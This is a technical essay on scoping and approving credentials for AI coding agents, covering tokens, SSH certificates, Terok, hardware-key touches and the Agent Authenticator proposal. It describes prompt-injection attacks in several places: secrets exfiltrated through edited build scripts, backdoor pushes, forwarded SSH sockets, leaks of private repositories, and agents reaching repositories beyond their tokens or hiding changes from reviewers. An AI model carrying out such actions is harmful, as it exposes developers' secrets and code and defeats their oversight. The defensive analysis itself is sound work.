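A short-lived token for one repository doesn't protect the credentials in builds that a push starts. Suppose the build for Ruth's project has an AWS key for the company's test servers and a token for publishing to npm. Her coding agent has a token that can change code in only this repository for an hour. An injected command edits the test script and pushes it to a new branch, the build runs the script, and the script sends both secrets to the attacker. If neither secret expires, the attacker still has access to AWS and npm after the agent's token expires.

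A fine-grained token needs a separate permission to change the files that define workflows. GitHub offers ready-made links for creating common tokens, and its link for updating code and opening pull requests includes this permission. GitHub notes that users should remove the permission if they don't need it, and most coding agents don't need it. A deploy key has either read-only or write access, so the developer can't allow other code changes while blocking workflow changes.

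Even without that permission, an attacker can change any script that an existing workflow runs, so builds of unreviewed code must not have access to valuable secrets. A token also can't restrict pushes to one branch, so Anthropic's Git proxy checks the branch itself.

Ordinary pushes made with `GITHUB_TOKEN` are an exception and shouldn't start a build. *GitHub API Tokens*, an unsigned reference page, says that the token never starts a workflow, which is too strong because the Nx attacker used a job's token to start the publishing workflow directly.

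Read access to one repository can also expose credentials for other systems. GitGuardian gave a version of ARTEX a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, some of them in old commits or on side branches. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine whenever it investigated, including in runs where the prompt didn't mention credentials. One was an AWS key that had been deleted in the next commit. The model declined to use the credentials it found, but an attacker's script would use them. Before Ruth gives a coding agent read access to a repository, she should revoke any working credentials in its history, because deleting them from the current files leaves them in the old commits.

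A fine-grained token with permission to manage SSH keys carries the same risk as GitHub CLI's broader tokens. GitHub warns that keys created with such a token keep working after an organization revokes the token. The `administration` permission carries a similar risk because it covers deploy keys and collaborators. An agent that edits code needs neither of these permissions.

### Short-lived SSH certificates for internal servers

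GitHub's tokens don't work on Ruth's three internal servers, which accept her SSH key indefinitely. OpenSSH can set a time limit with a certificate, which is a public key and a list of restrictions, signed together by a key that the servers trust. The certificate authority, a program run by Ruth's company, holds the signing key.

1. At the start of a session, Ruth's laptop creates a new SSH key pair and sends the public key to the certificate authority.
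2. The authority checks that Ruth has logged in to the company's systems. It then signs the public key together with the account names it may be used for, a start time and an end time.
3. The laptop loads the private key and the certificate into a separate SSH agent and gives only that agent's socket to the container.
4. When a program in the container logs in to a server, it presents the certificate and asks the SSH agent for a signature as usual. The server checks both signatures, the time and the account name.

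Each server needs only the authority's public key, so nobody has to add Ruth's new key to three servers every morning. The time limit has no effect unless her old key is off the servers' lists or out of the container.

The authority can also add `force-command`, which makes the server run one command, such as a script that prints recent test logs, whatever the client requests. `source-address` limits the network addresses from which the certificate works. This would block an attacker who uses the container's SSH agent to log in from their own computer, but not one who sends the connection through the container. OpenSSH also allows an interactive terminal and several kinds of forwarding unless the authority removes them, and a coding agent that only reads logs needs none of these.

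A certificate lists account names but not servers. If it is valid for the account `ruth`, it works on every server that trusts the authority and has an account with that name. To limit it to one server, administrators can configure each server to accept only certificates with a particular label, such as `test-logs`, for a given account.

The server checks the certificate's expiry time only at login, so a session the attacker opens at 10:59 stays open after the certificate expires at 11:00. If the attacker gets an ordinary command line, they can also add a permanent key to Ruth's account, as the Matrix.org attacker did. A one-hour certificate therefore needs either a forced command or servers that ignore keys added by users. The Matrix.org team's changes included ignoring such keys.

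### Warski's fine-grained token

In *Secure & Dangerous Claude Code + VS Code setup*, Adam Warski (2026) runs Claude Code in a VS Code dev container without permission prompts. He wanted it to work on an issue, push the result and open a pull request, without being able to use his SSH key or touch other repositories. So he empties `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, the variable that tells programs where to find the SSH agent, in the container and passes in a fine-grained GitHub token as an environment variable.

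This is a large improvement on VS Code's defaults and takes only a few lines of configuration. An injected command can still copy the token, but can use it only on the repositories and with the permissions he selected. He keeps the token in a file in the parent directory, outside the mounted project, so that several projects can share it. But the token then has to cover all of those projects, so an attacker in one project's container also gets access to the other projects' repositories.

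The limits may also be easier to bypass than Warski suggests. He writes that the empty variable makes the host's SSH agent inaccessible, but it only hides the socket's address, and a command that finds the forwarded socket can still use the agent. GitHub CLI uses the token automatically, but Git doesn't, and his published scripts don't configure Git to use it. He switched the repository to an HTTPS address, for which VS Code offers the host's saved login by default. If his host has a saved login, Git in the container may be pushing with that instead of the token. In Huang's test, a coding agent with a one-repository token cloned an unrelated private repository for much the same reason.

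Warski sets his own name as the author of Claude Code's commits, so neither the commits nor the token distinguishes Claude's work from his. He left network restrictions for a later version, and notes that Claude could still send the code elsewhere.

### Pasting the token again after each rebuild

The developers of claude-sandbox, a tool for running Claude Code in dev containers, decided against storing the GitHub token where a rebuilt container could find it. *Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild* (2026) explains that fine-grained tokens typically cover several repositories. If several containers shared a stored token, an attacker in one of them could reach every repository it covered. Users therefore paste the token again after each rebuild, which takes a few seconds. A setting leaves the token out of sessions that don't need to push.

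This limits which containers have the token but doesn't shorten its life. If a user pastes the same one-year token each time, an attacker who copied it from the first container can still use it after the tenth rebuild. Users choose the token's repositories and expiry, and the project's documentation recommends one repository and a short lifetime. Users could create a new token at each rebuild, though that takes longer than pasting the old one.

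### Firestone's bot account

In *Containing Claude try1*, Gabe Firestone describes giving his coding agent its own account on the code host Codeberg. The account can read the repositories in a small organization he created, push commits and open pull requests, while his own account is the administrator. The container gets the agent account's SSH key and access token. Firestone also deletes the SSH agent sockets that VS Code forwards, which goes further than Warski's empty variable. The deletion runs when the container starts, so it would miss a socket that VS Code creates later.

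The key and token are readable files with no stated expiry. An attacker could copy them and act as the bot from anywhere until Firestone removed them, but couldn't use them to act as Firestone or open his other repositories. If he adds the bot to more projects, the same key would give access to those too.

A separate account for the coding agent also shows which changes the agent made, provided that people don't use that account for their own work. Firestone needed a second copy of each repository to work under his own name and usually didn't bother, so some of his own changes appear as the bot's.

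GitHub calls such an account a machine user. Its terms allow machine users for automation, but a person must create them. GitHub gives every collaborator on a personally owned repository write access, so a read-only bot is possible only in an organization.

### Terok's project keys and local repositories

Terok is an open-source tool from two German research institutes. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) assume that the coding agent and all the code it produces are untrustworthy, and rely on the host machine and the container software to confine them. Terok creates a separate SSH key for each project, and the developer registers it with the code host. According to Terok's *Shared Directories*, the private key stays on the host machine.

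Terok also gives each task its own copy of the repository on the host, and the coding agent fetches from and pushes to that copy. The developer reviews the changes and forwards the approved ones to GitHub. The coding agent can therefore make fifty small commits without supervision, and a push caused by prompt injection doesn't start a build on GitHub, because the code stays on the developer's computer until it is approved. A repository-scoped token alone doesn't prevent such a build. This protection depends on the developer noticing the malicious change, which is hard, according to the paper, if the coding agent tries to hide it.

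The project's SSH key could undermine this arrangement. The documentation describes an SSH agent that lets containers use the key. If a task can access the agent and reach GitHub, and the key has write permission, an injected command could push directly and skip the review. A developer who forwards commits with their own login can avoid this by registering the project's key as read-only.

Terok gives each task a placeholder for API keys and revokes it when the task ends. But all tasks share one permanent placeholder for Claude subscription logins, and a proxy keeps renewing the real login behind it. The tasks also share writable settings directories, so instructions planted during one task could affect another. By default, Terok names the AI model as a commit's author and the human as its committer. This helps keep attribution accurate, but a command in the container can presumably change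 both names.

The paper explains which risks each safeguard addresses but doesn't report any attacks on the finished system, so it's unclear how well the safeguards work together.

### Setup, cross-repository work and token administration

Narrow credentials are awkward for work that spans several projects. If Ruth wants the coding agent to change a library and the four programs that use it, she needs five deploy keys, because GitHub doesn't accept the same key for two repositories. One fine-grained token could cover all five, but only if the repositories have the same owner. An installation token can cover up to 500 repositories in one installation, so it suits this work better, provided that whatever requests the token limits it to those five.

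Developers can't use fine-grained tokens to contribute to a public repository whose owner hasn't made them a member, or to work in an organization as outside collaborators. In both cases, GitHub's alternative is a classic token, which can access everything the user can. For a public project, a developer can let the coding agent push to the developer's fork with a fine-grained token, then open the pull request by hand.

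Separate tokens also take time to manage. GitHub allows each user 50 fine-grained tokens, so Ruth could have one for each of her 40 repositories. If each lasted 30 days, the default in GitHub's ready-made links, she would have to replace more than one a day. People in that position tend to choose a longer expiry or give one token access to several repositories. Ruth can avoid most of this work by creating tokens only for the projects where a coding agent is working, currently one.

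An app removes the daily work because a program on the host can request a token whenever a task starts. But someone has to write or install that program and protect the app's private key, and an organization's owner usually has to approve the app. For one developer with one project, a fine-grained token that expires after a week takes a few minutes to create and provides most of the protection.

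## Approval for each use: the Agent Authenticator proposal

A one-hour token for one repository still lets an injected command push a backdoor to that repository. A developer could prevent this by approving each use of a login in person, and some tools already prompt for approval. These prompts show which key a program is requesting, but not what the program will do with it. A preprint from November 2026 proposes tying each approval to a specific action, though its author hasn't built the system.

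### What today's prompts show

Developers can get an approval step from OpenSSH, the password manager 1Password, or a hardware key. A hardware key is a small device, such as a YubiKey, that keeps private keys on its own chip and can require a touch before it signs.

| Method | What the developer sees | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's `ssh-add -c` | The key's name and fingerprint | One signature |
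| 1Password's default setting | The application and the key | Everything the application does with that key until 1Password locks |
| Hardware key with a "cached" touch policy | Nothing on screen | Every signature with that key in the next 15 seconds |

When a developer loads a key with `ssh-add -c`, the SSH agent asks for approval before each use. According to OpenBSD's manual, the agent runs a separate program, `ssh-askpass`, to show the dialog. That program runs on the host, so an injected command in the container can't click the button. But the dialog doesn't show the repository, the destination or the change, so a push to GitHub, a login to an internal server and a commit signature all produce the same dialog.

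In 2013 Ángel González suggested on an OpenSSH mailing list that the dialog should also show the requesting program and the destination. Gillmor (2013) replied in *RFC* that OpenSSH could already show the program but would need a protocol extension for the destination. The destination constraints that OpenSSH added in 2022 give the SSH agent the destination, but the dialog for a constrained key adds only the account name (always `git` on GitHub) and calls the server a "listed host".

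1Password's approvals are broader. By default, a developer who approves a `git pull` won't see a prompt for the `git push` that follows, according to 1Password's security documentation. With forwarding, approving a request from a cloud development environment lets every process under the same user account there use that key. A dev container probably works the same way, so approving the coding agent's first fetch would also approve an injected push.

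A stricter setting asks for approval of every request, but the prompt still shows only the application and the key. When a request comes from a background window, 1Password also holds back the prompt and shows a dot on its icon. A coding agent often works in the background, so its push may wait until the developer notices the dot.

1Password's prompt for website logins is more detailed. When Claude needs to sign in to a site, the prompt lists the logins Claude wants and can include its reason, which 1Password treats as an untrusted claim. Approval lasts for one session, up to nine hours. 1Password warns that it doesn't control what Claude does after signing in, so here too the user approves access rather than a particular action.

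### What a touch proves

A touch proves that someone is at the machine but doesn't show them what the key is signing. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project for maintaining repositories with coding agents, notes that `gpg` displays nothing while it waits for a touch. The wait looks like a stuck command, and `gpg` eventually times out. A coding agent working overnight would therefore stop at its first signed commit.

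The guide recommends the cached policy, which lets a developer re-sign a dozen commits with one touch. The policy also lets an injected command sign a commit without another touch if it acts within 15 seconds of a legitimate touch. GitLab's runbooks also recommend a cached policy for YubiKeys that staff use for both SSH and commit signing. If one key on the device does both jobs, the device can't distinguish a commit signature from a login.

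Magpie adds a full-screen window that shows the waiting command, such as a commit with the message "fix the parser", and its directory. This helps a developer with several sessions open. But the window's text comes from the command the coding agent is about to run, not from the data the key signs, and an attacker can write any commit message.

Magpie requires a touch for signatures but not for SSH logins. Most logins are for fetching code, and Claude Code already asks before a `git push`, so according to the guide, another confirmation "only teaches the hand to touch without reading". *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026), the design document behind the guide, adds that a push can carry only commits that someone has approved by touch. This is true only if the code host rejects unsigned commits, because an injected command can turn off signing for its own commit.

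### Four classes of failure

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, starts from five incidents, including the 2025 Nx attack, and identifies four classes of failure.

- **Ambient bearer secrets:** the coding agent and other programs on the machine can read the login, and it works from anywhere.
- **Controls inside the coding agent:** text that hijacks the coding agent can also get around its safeguards.
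- **Excessive scope:** the login allows far more than the task needs and lasts far longer.
- **Missing attribution:** the service can't tell the coding agent from its user, and no record links an action to the person who authorized it.

One of the five incidents involved a GitHub connector in 2025. A malicious issue in a public repository made a coding agent read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, so a token limited to one repository would have kept the others private.

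Ganesan argues that no existing mechanism addresses all four failures. A credential proxy with an installation token limited to one repository comes close, but it doesn't record who approved a particular push.

### How the design ties an approval to an action

The design is based on the passkey, a key pair that a user creates for one website and usually keeps in secure hardware. The browser lets a passkey work only on that website, so a fake site can't use it. Passkeys don't suit a coding agent working alone because each login requires a person.

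The Agent Authenticator is a background program that runs outside the coding agent's sandbox. It creates a separate key for each coding agent and service. The private keys stay in the computer's secure hardware, such as the Secure Enclave on a Mac, and no program can copy them out.

The user first signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions that the coding agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Suppose Ruth's mandate covers one repository and requires approval for each push. If GitHub supported the design, a push would go roughly as follows.

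1. GitHub sends a challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The program that runs the coding agent reads the destination from the live encrypted connection. The model can't supply a different one.
3. The authenticator checks the destination and the action against Ruth's mandate, and refuses anything outside it.
4. It builds a record containing the destination, the challenge, the action and a hash of the mandate, and sends Ruth a summary of the action.
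5. Ruth approves, and her passkey signs a hash of the record.
6. The authenticator signs the record with the coding agent's key and attaches Ruth's approval.
7. GitHub checks the signatures, the challenge and the mandate. It then issues a short-lived token that is useless without the coding agent's key.

If an attacker changes any part of the record, its hash changes and Ruth's approval no longer matches. But her passkey can't display the record, so she depends on the authenticator's software to show an accurate summary. For actions that don't need fresh approval, the authenticator signs without asking her.

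The paper doesn't explain how the authenticator would get the contents of a Git push. Ganesan proposes connecting it to Git as a credential helper or an SSH agent, but neither normally receives the repository's name, let alone the branch or the commits. To show Ruth the change, the design would need a component that reads the push, as Anthropic's Git proxy does.

The record would also have to include the new commit's identifier, and GitHub would have to accept the token only for that commit. Otherwise an injected command could request approval for a harmless push and then send a different commit to the same branch.

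### What a service would have to change

GitHub would have to register a key for each coding agent, check mandates and approvals, and issue tokens tied to those keys. Ganesan builds on existing standards such as OAuth to reduce this work. A service could leave the policy checks to a company's login system but would still have to check the signatures itself. The service could also base its rules on how well the hardware protects a key, for example by accepting a package release only if the key is in secure hardware and a person has approved it.

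For services that don't support the design, the authenticator can get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it away from the model. The authenticator then works much like a credential proxy with an approval prompt, and the service can't check whether anyone approved the action.

### Threat model and limits

The threat model covers four attackers:

- someone who plants text that the coding agent reads
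- malicious code running under the developer's own account
- someone who runs a server that the coding agent might contact
- someone who has altered the software image of a cloud sandbox

Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, compromised login systems, and people who knowingly approve harmful actions.

The authenticator signs only for processes it launched, which is meant to block malicious code on the same machine. This should stop an install script that Ruth runs in her own terminal. It probably wouldn't stop a script that the coding agent runs, because the authenticator would treat that script as part of the coding agent. Ganesan also concedes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature.

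Ganesan rates the Nx attack as "blocked" because the script would have found no credentials on disk. That seems right for credential theft, but if a coding agent installed the package, a rewritten script could still request any action that the mandate allows without fresh approval.

These ratings are judgments rather than test results. Ganesan hasn't built a full authenticator and reports no measurements of speed, usability or deployment. The security argument is informal, and Ganesan leaves a formal proof for later. Ganesan acknowledges that approvals can cause fatigue, and that whether people review such prompts carefully "needs user studies".

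### Would people read the prompt?

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. If Ruth approved malicious pushes at that rate, she would block only about one in 14.

That is a pessimistic assumption. Most requests were presumably harmless, so even a careful user would have approved most of them. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic doesn't report. Its claim that users pay less attention over time is plausible, but the 93% figure doesn't prove it. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude Code more often, so some of them may have been supervising it differently.

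Ganesan proposes asking for approval only for the actions listed in the mandate. A developer who sees three prompts a day, each about a push or a release, may read them more carefully than one who sees a hundred about routine commands. Potiuk argues similarly from work on Magpie, where an early rule made Claude Code ask before every GitHub CLI command, even those that only read data. A sweep across thirty trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and "the hundredth gets the attention the first deserved". Magpie now offers a read-only program that runs without asking and another that can write and asks every time.

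This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, but the company doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Potiuk and Ganesan don't offer data on this either.

The nearest real case is the Nx project's manual approval of npm releases. It may have helped in May 2026, when an attacker poisoned the project's VS Code extension but not its npm packages, but no published account describes anyone reading a malicious release request and refusing it. Even when requests are rare, a malicious one can succeed, as the single email in Anthropic's phishing exercise did.

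### Ruth's injected push

Suppose Ruth moves her SSH and GPG keys to a hardware key that requires a touch to use either one, and forwards her SSH and GPG agents to the container. She asks her coding agent to fix a login bug on the branch `fix-login`, and expects to touch the hardware key once for the commit and once for the push.

The injected command commits a backdoor before the real fix is ready. Ruth sees the key waiting for a touch, assumes the fix is done, and touches it. She touches it again for the push. If the real commit follows within 15 seconds of her first touch, the key signs it without another touch, so she may not notice that there were two commits.

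The next table compares the touch with a prompt that shows the repository, the branch and the change.

| What the injected command does | With a bare touch | With the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes to another of her 40 repositories | Looks like the push she expects | She can see the wrong repository name |
| Pushes to the project's main branch | Looks like the push she expects | She can see the wrong branch name |
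| Pushes a backdoor to `fix-login` | Looks like the push she expects | The names are right, so she has to find the backdoor in the change |

A summary such as "3 files changed" wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Ruth would have to read the changed lines, possibly on her phone, and a backdoor can be one plausible-looking line among hundreds.

If her mandate allowed pushes only to `fix-login` in this repository, the authenticator would refuse a push to any other branch or repository without asking her. She would see prompts only for pushes to the expected branch, and she would have to read the code to spot an attack there. She would be safer reviewing the commit on her laptop first and approving the push only if the prompt shows the same commit identifier.
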